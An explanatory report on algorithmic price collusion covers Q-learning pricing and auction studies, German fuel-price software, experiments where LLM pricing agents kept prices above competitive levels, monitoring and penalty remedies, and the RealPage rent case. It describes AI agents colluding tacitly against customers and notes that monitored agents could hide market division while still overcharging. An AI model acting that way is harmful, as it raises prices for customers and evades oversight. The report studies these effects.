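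A stronger reason for doubt is that prices return to their high level almost regardless of what disturbed them. In 89% of pairs, all 225 possible states lead back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. Even when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the tables with random numbers, the programs returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though more slowly. Calvano and colleagues had found that every state led back in 92% of sessions, and took this as evidence that the programs could restart cooperation after any disturbance. This result fits both interpretations, so the rebound is weak evidence of a threat.

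A seller might profit from a cleverer deviation than cutting its price once and then returning to its usual strategy. Once a rival's strategy is fixed, a computer can work out the best possible reply to it over all future rounds. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this for every program and found that the best reply raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Calvano and colleagues had concluded that even a smart opponent could gain very little, since their programs missed out on only 0.2% of profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to method. As they read it, the earlier check considered one change at a time, after which the program returned to its old strategy. Their own programs had less time to settle, which explains part of the 17.5%, but the gain was still 10.4% in five pairs that they trained until the strategies were stable.

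On this evidence, the programs' reactions make a simple undercut unprofitable, as Calvano and colleagues found, but would not deter a seller who could plan ahead. Prices stay high because neither program tries the sequences of prices that would be more profitable. Customers pay the same high prices whether the cause is deterrence or the programs' failure to try these sequences.

### Advertisers that learn to bid low

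A related result from advertising involves no memory. Websites often auction advertising space in the moment before a page appears, and advertisers use software to bid. The highest bidder pays its own bid in a *first-price auction* and the runner-up's bid in a *second-price auction*.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning programs bid against each other in runs of a million auctions. The item was always worth 1 to both, and they could bid anything from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Competition should push both bids to 0.95, and in second-price auctions it did. In first-price auctions, the average winning bid was only 0.24. At that price, a seller of ad space would lose about three-quarters of its competitive revenue to the advertisers.

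These programs could not punish each other because they kept no record of earlier bids. Suppose both bid 0.20 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.40 per auction on average. If one tries 0.25, it wins every auction and earns 0.75. The other now earns nothing, so it searches for a better bid and eventually tries 0.25 too, and each then earns 0.375. Each program updates its estimate only for the bid it has just made, so both still have a high estimate for 0.20 and tend to drift back down. In a second-price auction, a winner pays the same whether it bids 0.25 or 0.95, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid, and the bids climb to the top.

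The low bids persisted even when the programs kept exploring. Banchio and Skrzypacz had them explore at a constant rate of 0.1% for 100 million auctions, and bids in first-price auctions still cycled among low values. Giving the programs more information did remove the problem. When Google switched its Ad Manager display auctions to the first-price format in 2019, it also began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. A program with this information can update its estimates for every bid after each auction. In the example, 0.20 would have lost to 0.25, so the program lowers its estimate for 0.20. In simulations where the programs had this information, bids rose close to the competitive level.

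This result counts against the prediction that stronger search does more harm, because the better-informed bidders compared their options more accurately than the others and did less damage. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that John Asker and colleagues found the same for pricing programs that ignore the future, whose prices fell to the competitive level once they also learned from the prices they had not charged. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, however, more exploration tended to raise profits, at least up to a point. Stronger search can therefore raise or lower prices, depending on what improves.

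In theory, pricing programs can also keep prices high without punishing rivals' price cuts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning sellers charge a high price no matter what their rivals did last round, which it calls "naive collusion". Under other conditions, Q-learning sellers do punish price cuts.

### From simulations to real sellers

The simulated programs learn very slowly. At the middle settings in the study by Calvano and colleagues, a session took 850,000 rounds on average. With a new price every five minutes, a session would last about eight years, and few firms would put up with partly random prices for that long. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the strategies settle, and that a firm could train its program in a simulated market first.

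Training beforehand has limited benefit because the programs adapt to a particular rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The programs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, but this still took tens of thousands of rounds. At five minutes per round, 40,000 rounds take about 20 weeks. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also switched rivals, but with learning turned off, and their price index stayed at 0.13. Language models may avoid this delay because they need no training for a specific market (Garra, 2026, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*).

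The findings also depend on details that a real firm might choose differently. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites an analysis in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude. With 100 available prices instead of 15, Calvano and colleagues still measured a profit gain of 70%, but the price index of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso fell to 0.24, equivalent to a profit gain of roughly 37%. Some of the difference may arise because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept training at two million rounds even though the table was much larger. Real shops can choose among hundreds of prices, so the result with 15 is probably near the high end of what such simple programs would achieve.

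It is also unclear how many firms use anything like Q-learning. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that it is widespread in pricing. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites evidence that companies use such methods, including Alibaba's pricing program, and adds that outside suppliers increasingly offer self-learning software to smaller sellers. The auction result has a similar weakness. According to *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the main bidding systems on large advertising platforms spread a fixed budget over many auctions, which is a different problem from learning what each bid is worth. The low bids could therefore be specific to Q-learning.

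### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which have had to report every price change to a public database in real time since 2013. The government wanted to help drivers find cheap fuel, but the data also let a station's software monitor its rivals continuously. Pricing software that learns from past sales became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

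No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so the economists inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's authors, explain the method in a summary with the same title. For each station, they looked for the week in which each of four habits changed most sharply:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how fast it reacted to rivals
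- how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responded to local weather

They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the market.

Adopters might have raised their margins anyway, for instance because they had better managers. To account for this, the study predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can subsidize new software, and its decision shouldn't depend on the manager of one station. Measured this way, adoption raised margins by about 15%. But a brand that promotes new software might change other things at the same time, which would distort the estimate.

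The differences between markets are harder to explain away. The most detailed figures are in an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), which used three markers of adoption and counted about 30% of stations as adopters. Average margins didn't change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted. If both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, and prices by 4 cents, which adds €2 to a 50-litre fill. In the later version, margins rose by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all adopted. If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too.

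Two further patterns resemble the simulations. Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own. They became no more likely to respond to a price rise, however, whereas the simulated programs reacted to both. The stations' behaviour looks more like price matching, which makes undercutting pointless because the rival follows at once.

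Stations might also have bought the same program. Harrington (2024) names one supplier, a2i Systems, whose software was widely adopted by German stations. Two stations with the same supplier could end up with high prices because their software shares data or a design, which is what tenants allege about RealPage's rent software. The study had no data on which company supplied each station, and Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators take a census of pricing software to find out. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or software company.

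Even if the programs learned to keep prices high by themselves, the law might do little to prevent it. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes US competition law as mainly a ban on backroom deals, which these programs don't make. Clark and Ershov say that a firm's independent decision to use pricing software would not break the law in most countries.

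Calvano and colleagues suggest that investigators could subpoena a suspect program and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which is impossible with a human manager. Later findings complicate this, because a program that keeps prices high with its usual rival may look almost competitive when tested against an unfamiliar one. Even with the original pair, a price rebound after a forced cut does not show that either program is deterring the other. Investigators would learn more by testing both programs together and measuring the prices they reach.

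### Giving more visibility to sellers who cut prices

An online marketplace can make price cuts more profitable by deciding which products shoppers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies two rules for doing this, in theory and with Q-learning sellers. Each program still maximizes its seller's profit, so the marketplace doesn't need access to anyone's code.

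Under the simpler rule, shoppers see only a fixed number of products, those with the lowest prices. If sellers compete, they cut their prices to cost to stay visible. Shoppers then have fewer products to choose from, but in theory they are better off even if the marketplace hides six products out of ten. If sellers collude fully, prices fall too little to make up for the lost choice, and shoppers are worse off.

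Under the second rule, a seller that cuts its price also gets extra visibility in later rounds, as long as it doesn't raise the price again and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. If the margin is 5 cents and a seller drops from $20 to $18, a rival can't take its place in the listings by charging $17.96. This makes it harder to retaliate against a price cut, so undercutting becomes more attractive. In theory, this breaks up full collusion even among sellers who care almost as much about future profit as about today's.

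Johnson and colleagues measured the effect as a change in *consumer surplus*, the difference between what shoppers were willing to pay and what they paid. Both rules lowered prices in simulated markets. The simple rule raised consumer surplus by more than 35% in the best cases but left shoppers worse off in others, particularly when the programs were set to weight future profit heavily. The second rule cut prices much further, even with that setting, and raised consumer surplus by more than 75% in the best cases.

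The theory behind the second rule assumes that sellers hold prices up by threatening to retaliate, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute. The measured gains don't depend on that assumption, because the simulated sellers were Q-learning programs and cut their prices regardless of what had been keeping prices high. In the published version of the study, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) offer the somewhat different explanation that the more complex rules stop the programs from taking turns at being visible and sharing the profits.

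However, a marketplace would have to want lower prices. Johnson and colleagues find that rules to help shoppers can also raise the marketplace's profit, depending on how it charges sellers. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale earns less if prices fall faster than the number of sales grows.

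## Language models that set prices

Unlike a Q-learning program, a language model can set plausible prices from the first round, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing. It follows written instructions, called a *prompt*, which include its objective, so a seller's wording can change what customers pay.

### Two prompts that both ask for profit

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues built for Q-learning programs. In that market, the competitive benchmark price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. They first tested five models as the only seller in a market, where the task is just to find the most profitable price. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 found it in all three trials, so they used it for the main experiment.

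Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each agent received its production cost, a price ceiling, and up to 100 rounds of past prices with its own sales and profits. It also received two files of notes, "plans" and "insights", that it had written the round before. It then wrote out its reasoning, replaced the notes and chose a price. The two agents could communicate only through prices.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. Neither prompt mentioned cooperating with the other seller. The first, P1, added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, P2, suggested "possibly risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

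The experiment consisted of 21 runs of each prompt in December 2023 and January 2024. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive benchmark over the last 50 rounds. Prices under P2 averaged 1.69, about 15% above the benchmark. Prices under P1 were substantially higher, and in some runs they exceeded what a monopolist would charge. Total profits under P1 were close to the maximum.

The extra phrases in P2 seem to have lowered prices by changing which ideas the agents pursued. P2 agents wrote more plans about undercutting and experimenting, while P1 agents wrote more about keeping prices in a range that had been profitable. Fish and colleagues also asked agents with each prompt whether cheaper products sell better, and all 20 answers under each were yes, so P2 probably didn't lower prices by adding this information. A pair of sellers does best when both use P1, but when one used P1 and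 the other used P2, the P2 seller charged less and earned more than its rival.

Neither prompt asks for anything illegal. A cautious merchant who checked would have been reassured, since GPT-4 told the experimenters in October 2024 that it would not help a user collude with other sellers. An owner who asked for long-run profit got it at customers' expense, perhaps without knowing how.

### Planting a worry about price wars

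The agents' notes contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Nearly all of these were about avoiding a price war, and 60% of those came from P1 agents. This is weak evidence, since the sentences are rare and a language model's stated reasons may have little to do with the price it sets.

Fish and colleagues therefore changed the notes to see how prices would respond. They reset all 42 runs to points in rounds 2 to 13, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and had it choose a price again. Repeating this with three such sentences gave 3,024 trials. The new prices averaged 0.039 higher than those in the original runs. Inserting sentences about undercutting instead made prices 0.038 lower. Both procedures erased the insights, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

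The sentences about price wars raised prices by 0.058 in P2 runs but only 0.020 in P1 runs, which suggests that P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars. The experiment shows that such text raises prices, but it doesn't show how much of the price gap between the two prompts is due to such text.

The punishments were mild. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower, a P1 agent's next price was on average about 0.01 lower, and a P2 agent's about 0.002 lower. These averages can hide a few harsh responses. By contrast, Q-learning programs in the same market lowered their own prices by about 13% after a forced price cut. GPT-4 seems to have tried to avoid price wars that its rival was not very likely to start.

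Asking the agents to care less about the future barely lowered prices. Fish and colleagues added a sentence to P2 saying that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which in theory makes undercutting more attractive. Prices averaged 1.685 over 12 runs, compared with 1.689 with the original P2. The new agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars, perhaps because the added sentence drew attention to the future.

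Prompt wording also affected profits when GPT-4 agents bid against each other in first-price auctions. Each agent's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when it pointed out that higher bids win more often. After every auction, the agents learned what bid would have been enough to win. That information had pushed Q-learning bidders close to the competitive level, but it did not do so for GPT-4 agents given the first prompt.

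### Later models

GPT-4 is now several generations old. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then two months old and has since been superseded. Prices averaged 1.79 over 21 runs, more than 20% above the competitive benchmark.

Garra repeated both prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and got weaker results. With P1, 76% of runs ended with prices above the competitive benchmark and about 5% with prices above the monopoly price. With P2, the average price was slightly below the competitive benchmark. The choice of prompt still affected prices, but prices were no longer too high under both prompts.

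In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had two GPT-5-mini agents compete in a similar market. Prices averaged 2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price and far above the monopoly level. The demand formula implies that at 2.31, 64% of customers buy nothing and each seller earns 23.9 per 100 customers, only about 7% more than the 22.3 it would earn at the competitive price. Because prices were above the monopoly level, the owners also earned less than they could have at a lower price.

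### When sellers differ

In most of these experiments, both sellers use the same model, prompt and data. Keppo and colleagues varied these one at a time, with ten runs for each combination. Their main agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The prompt instructed patient agents to value a dollar of profit in the next round at 95 cents, and short-sighted agents to value it at nothing.

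| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, the other doesn't | 1.58 | 7% |
| 32 billion and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and Q-learning program still learning | 1.58 | 8% |

The effects of patience and data match the Q-learning results, where programs that gave little weight to the future or had no memory of past prices did not keep prices high. A difference in model size does not change the agents' goal or the information they have. It only increased the time they took to settle, from 195 rounds to 458.

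Short-sightedness lowered prices here but not in the GPT-4 experiment. Keppo and colleagues instructed their model to place zero value on future profit, whereas the GPT-4 prompt only expressed a preference for earlier profit. Their model had also been trained to reason at length before answering, which may make it follow a numerical goal more closely.

Keppo and colleagues also conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion, but they measured every market against the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, and the monopoly price rises. Recalculating both benchmarks from the demand formula changes the result considerably.

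| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

With three sellers, prices reached the full monopoly level. Four sellers overcharged by the same percentage as two, but their prices ended up much further from the monopoly level. With five sellers, prices had not settled after 1,000 rounds. The figure reported for that market is the lowest price in the final round, so the average customer may have paid more.

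### Markets that mix companies' models

Competing shops might well buy pricing tools built on models from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested combinations of models in September, in a market with four sellers. The test used the cheapest current models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Lee ran 11 combinations 20 times each, with a shortened P1 as the prompt and 200 rounds per run. The table shows the profit-gain index for eight of these combinations, where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is monopoly.

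| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers did not compete either. Their prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that few customers bought, which kept profits low. A regulator who looked only at profits would have mistaken this for a competitive market.

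Much of the pattern comes from the opening rounds. In every run, all Gemini sellers started at 3.00 and all Claude sellers at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds before both models nearly stopped changing them, so markets that started higher tended to stay higher. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices settled at 3.00, and the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium even though each earned less than half its competitive profit.

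Once prices had settled, the sellers rarely retaliated. After a rival undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next round 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. As with the Q-learning programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied, high prices lasted with little threat of retaliation. DeepSeek sellers took advantage of this. In the markets they shared with Gemini, they charged 1.79 against Gemini's 1.85 and earned more, by about 28% of what each seller stood to gain from full collusion. An investigator who looked for the firm that led prices up would find one that gained relatively little from the increase.

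The profit gain averaged 0.31 across all the mixed markets, compared with 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most effects of particular mixtures are also uncertain, because Lee tested seven mixtures and few effects would stand out after correcting for multiple comparisons. The clearest effect was in the market with one of each model, where half the runs ended near the competitive level.

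This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that differences between sellers weaken collusion, because the two studies varied different things. Keppo and colleagues found large effects when sellers had different goals or information, but almost none when one seller used a larger model than another. Lee gave every seller the same goal and information and changed only the model. It is safest to assume that customers are not reliably protected from collusion when sellers buy their software from different companies.

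How a firm connects the model to its data may matter as much as which model it picks. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical products, where the seller with the lowest price takes the whole market. Agents that saw the raw list of past prices and set one price per round kept prices high. Other agents saw a summary of their own results and, every 25 rounds, set the probability of charging each price. When agents of this second kind competed with each other, prices fell towards the competitive level. The second arrangement is much cheaper to run because the firm queries the model less often. Most of the other pricing experiments described here used the first arrangement, so they may overstate the danger from firms that choose the cheaper one.

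### Warnings, penalties and new competitors

Garra used the DeepSeek-V3.1 market to compare three remedies. The first added a warning to the prompt that the market was monitored. The second left the prompt alone and subtracted expected damages from each seller's profit:

reported profit = profit − (probability of detection × accumulated overcharge)

The probability of detection rose as average prices moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. A seller that earned 30, had built up an overcharge of 20 and faced a 10% chance of detection would see a profit of 28 (30 minus 10% of 20). Nobody told the agents about this formula, and their notes gave no clear sign that they had noticed it. The design follows a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge change the price a cartel eventually charges, but a fixed fine does not.

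The third remedy added another seller, which picked random prices around 1.47. With this seller in the market, the competitive price for the other two falls to about 1.38. The results below are for P1, with seven runs each.

| Remedy | Average price | Relative to competitive price | Runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | +17% | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | +7% | 6 of 7 |
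| Expected damages | 1.51 | +2% | 3 of 7 |
| Active third seller | 1.33 | −4% | 0 of 7 |

The warning removed 58% of the overcharge and the damages removed 86%. One would expect this ranking if incentives matter more than words, but seven runs per remedy are very few. If the two remedies were equally likely to leave a run above the competitive price, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as six against three about 27% of the time. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but a regulator can't easily create a competitor, and some of the drop came from customers having another place to shop.

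Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, ran a larger test in a different kind of market. Two firms choose how much of each of two goods to produce, and a good's price falls as its total output rises. The firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each mostly leaves one good to the other. The study scored this division from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), relative to what competing firms would do. It used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matched and mixed pairs, with 90 runs for each of three sets of rules.

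With no rules against collusion, the average score was 3.1 and half the runs showed severe collusion. A written ban on collusion and market division in the prompt did not reliably help. Under the third set of rules, software watched the firms' public results for signs of market division and applied published sanctions that escalated from a warning to a fine to suspension. Firms also had ways to return to good standing. The average score fell to 1.8, and the share of runs with severe collusion fell to 5.6%.

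The sanctions deter collusion only if p × S is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding, where p is the probability that the monitor detects collusion and S is the expected loss once it does. If colluding brings in an extra 10 per round and the monitor detects it a quarter of the time, S must be at least 40.

The firms also received a notice every round with their status, the penalties they faced and how to recover. The third set of rules therefore combined a penalty with a repeated, specific warning, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Garra's hidden damages are useful here because they lowered prices without any written warning. The monitor also looked for the same pattern that the score measures, so firms could have improved their scores by dividing the market less visibly while still charging too much.

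However, when Keppo and colleagues told pairs of patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without saying how, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the production cost of 1. No penalty in these experiments had as large an effect. Each condition had only five runs, but the drop is too big to be noise. GPT-5-mini may follow instructions more literally than DeepSeek-V3.1, or the wording may matter, since asking agents to avoid collusion is more direct than telling them that someone is watching. But the written ban in the two-goods market was also direct, and half the pairings there included GPT-5-mini. Perhaps it is harder to tell which choices count as collusion when firms set quantities.

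These experiments are the most direct test of prediction 3, that adding a penalty for harm to the objective works better than asking for restraint. They support it only moderately. Two comparisons favour penalties, but both used simulated markets with two main sellers, and together they covered four models. The GPT-5-mini result shows that a plain request can be enough for some models, which a theory about ranking strategies by score would not predict.

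Another problem with a request is that, outside the laboratory, a seller's owner would have good reason to delete it. At a price of 1.04, each GPT-5-mini seller would earn about 2 per 100 customers, a tenth of its competitive profit. Keppo and colleagues point out that a regulator might be unable to check whether the instruction was still there. A penalty doesn't depend on the owner's goodwill, but calculating Garra's version requires knowing the competitive price. In the simulation, a formula gives that price, but a regulator would have to estimate it from a market where prices may already be too high.

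## RealPage's rent software and Amazon's Nessie

In most of the pricing experiments, each seller's program used its own results and its rivals' prices. Many American landlords bought their rent-setting software from one company, RealPage, which also had access to their competitors' private records. Tenants, states and the US Justice Department accused RealPage of using those records to help landlords keep rents high. RealPage denied the accusation, and its settlement with the department did not resolve whether the software broke the law.

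### From private leases to a recommended rent

RealPage has three pricing programs: AI Revenue Management (AIRM), the older YieldStar, and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought in 2017. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a filing that explains the settlement to the court, describes how they work. AIRM and YieldStar took data on rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy from the software that landlords use to manage leases and collect rent. LRO relied on data that landlords typed in, which sometimes included competitors' private information.

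AIRM uses one model to predict how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a unit, and two others to predict how likely current tenants are to renew. Suppose 20 leases are about to expire in a building, the software predicts 12 renewals, and the landlord wants 19 of those units occupied. Roughly speaking, the software then searches for a rent that will attract seven new tenants. Landlords receive a new recommendation every day.

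RealPage and its accusers disagree about how much competitors' data mattered. RealPage says that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rents (quoted in Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*). The software then uses pooled, anonymized rents from many sources to estimate how sensitive tenants are to price, and therefore how far to move the rent. The Justice Department called the private data "critical inputs".

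### Features that favoured increases

The software also used competitors' data to set a range for each recommendation. The Justice Department alleged that it never recommended a rent below the bottom of this range but sometimes recommended one above the top. Suppose the range is $1,500 to $2,000, and the models would otherwise recommend $1,400 in a weak month and $2,100 in a strong one. If the software raises the first to $1,500 but leaves the second at $2,100, the average recommendation rises from $1,750 to $1,800.

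Another rule raised the recommended rent once a type of apartment reached its target occupancy. A lower target also led to a higher rent, because a landlord who needs fewer tenants can charge more. The settlement forbids RealPage from artificially lowering these targets.

Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the government alleged that RealPage made this tedious. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2024) summarizes the allegation that AIRM users had to give a business reason for each rejection, separately for every floor plan. RealPage also allegedly pushed landlords to turn on a setting that accepted recommendations automatically. The amended complaint (Federal Register, 2025) describes RealPage's pricing advisers as a "check and balance" on property managers.

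Managers reportedly accepted 80% to 90% of the software's recommendations. A rate that high would show that the software influenced rents, but not that it fixed them, since managers would also accept most recommendations from a tool that simply forecast demand well.

### What happened to rents

The most detailed evidence comes from Calder-Wang and Kim. They used surveys, press releases and archived websites to work out which management companies had bought pricing software, and when. They matched this to yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019, in a dataset that grew to 37,216 buildings.

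Pricing software can help each landlord respond faster to the market, which lowers rents in a recession and raises them in a boom, or it can recommend the rents that maximize the landlords' combined profit, which are higher than any of them would choose alone. In 2008–2010, rents were lower and occupancy was higher in buildings that used the software than in similar buildings that didn't. In the recovery of 2014–2016, the reverse was true. The recession result is good evidence that the software made rents more responsive, but the recovery result could come from either responsiveness or joint profit maximization.

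Calder-Wang and Kim therefore compared neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Better forecasting alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. But higher local costs could also have raised rents and emptied apartments, so this comparison was also inconclusive.

Their final test used a model of how renters in ten cities choose among apartments. They calculated each building's costs from the observed rents, first assuming that each landlord maximized its own profit, then assuming that users of the same program maximized their joint profit. The better assumption should produce costs unrelated to factors such as the number of similar apartments nearby, which affect a landlord's pricing power but not its costs. The test favoured joint profit maximization among users of YieldStar and, separately, among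 users of LRO before RealPage bought it. It found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. The result for the merged company in 2018–2019 was inconclusive.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the increase at $25 a month per apartment in their paper, dated 18 February 2026, but at $53 in slides for a conference six days later.

| Estimate | Per apartment per month | Share of rent | US total per year |
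|---|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, paper | $25 | 1.7% | $1.3 billion |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, slides | $53 | 3.7% | $2.7 billion |
| Council of Economic Advisers | $70 | 4% | $3.8 billion |

The shares in the first two rows are based on the ten-city average rent of $1,431, and the totals multiply the monthly figures by 4.2 million apartments. The paper's own total is about $1.5 billion.

The Council of Economic Advisers assumed that coordination occurs and calculated what it would cost. Its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) uses two figures from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. If one building raises its rent by 1%, demand for its apartments falls by 4.79%. If all buildings do so, demand falls by only 1.93%, because tenants have fewer cheaper alternatives. The Council assumed that when landlords using the same program raise rents together by 1%, the drop in demand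 is between these two figures, depending on the group's market share.

As a simplified example of the estimate, suppose the group has a fifth of a city's apartments and charges $1,750. The group's figure is then 4.79 − 0.2 × (4.79 − 1.93), or about 4.22. A profit-maximizing seller's margin is its price divided by this number, so the margin is $415 and the cost $1,335. A landlord acting alone with the same cost would charge about $1,687, or $63 less.

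The Council's estimate therefore does not independently support Calder-Wang and Kim's, and it would be wrong if landlords did not coordinate. Both estimates could also be too low, because they leave out landlords who did not use the software but raised their rents when others did.

Doane, Froeb and two colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that landlords have little to gain from coordinating. Average occupancy was 94.3% in February 2026, and a nearly full building cannot take many tenants from a rival that raises its rent. They also think that sharing occupancy data can lower rents, because a landlord who knows rivals have empty apartments will compete harder for tenants. Two of the four have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. Their argument is based on theory and simulations, and it mainly explains why the effect might be small. Their figure for the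 effect, about 1.5%, comes from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. Even the estimate of $25 a month comes to $300 a year for each household.

RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, made the stronger claim that the company's use of private data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies (Rico, 2025, *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*). Signed rents are typically lower than advertised ones, so software that used only advertised rents might recommend rents that were too high. The recession results support part of this defence, but the neighbourhood comparison and the test of joint profit are evidence against it as a general claim. RealPage's chief executive at the time, Dana Jones, blamed high rents on "the lack of housing supply". The Council agreed that this was the root cause, but coordination could still have raised rents further.

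Prosecutors also cited a landlord who had raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software, according to ProPublica, the news organization whose 2022 investigation led to the first lawsuits. That figure is weak evidence of the software's effect without a comparison to similar buildings over the same months.

### Discovery or design

The software forecast demand in more detail than a manager could, but people designed most of what the government objected to. RealPage's staff decided to pool private data, set the floor and promoted automatic acceptance. The Justice Department alleged that the company and its clients knew the design would align rents and spoke of a rising tide that lifts all ships. One landlord allegedly called the use of other subscribers' data "classic price fixing".

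Some of the alleged coordination hardly needed software. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, lists allegations that landlords contacted competitors directly about rents and occupancy, and regularly phoned around for information. The Justice Department (2025) gives another example, in which a director at Greystar, the country's largest landlord, shared Greystar's automatic acceptance settings with a competitor, Willow Bridge.

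The software's own effect on rents depends on whether it estimated how demand responds when one building raises its rent or when all of them do. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the code and could not tell whether it calculated the best rent for each landlord or for all its users together. In principle, a program could come to do the second without anyone intending it. By the Council's figures, a building that raises its rent by 5% loses about 24% of its demand if it acts alone, but only about 10% if every building does the same. A program trained on years in which its users mostly raised rents together might therefore estimate the loss at 10% and recommend higher rents to everyone. Nobody has shown that this happened at RealPage.

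High rents also do not prove collusion. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that better information can change prices even when every landlord acts alone. Their preliminary work tries to separate rents that better information could explain from rents that only a threat of retaliation could sustain.

Landlords paid for higher revenue, so specification gaming is a poor description of the case. If the allegations are true, the firms got the result they wanted at tenants' expense, and at least some managers understood how.

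### The settlement

The Justice Department and RealPage announced their settlement on 24 November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage paid no damages to the government and admitted no wrongdoing. The main terms restrict the software and its data.

| | Alleged practice | Settlement |
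|---|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Competitors' private data as an input | The landlord's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Current private data | Private data at least 12 months old, none from active leases |
| Local detail | Rents aligned within local markets | Nothing finer than a state for existing models, or the whole country for new ones |
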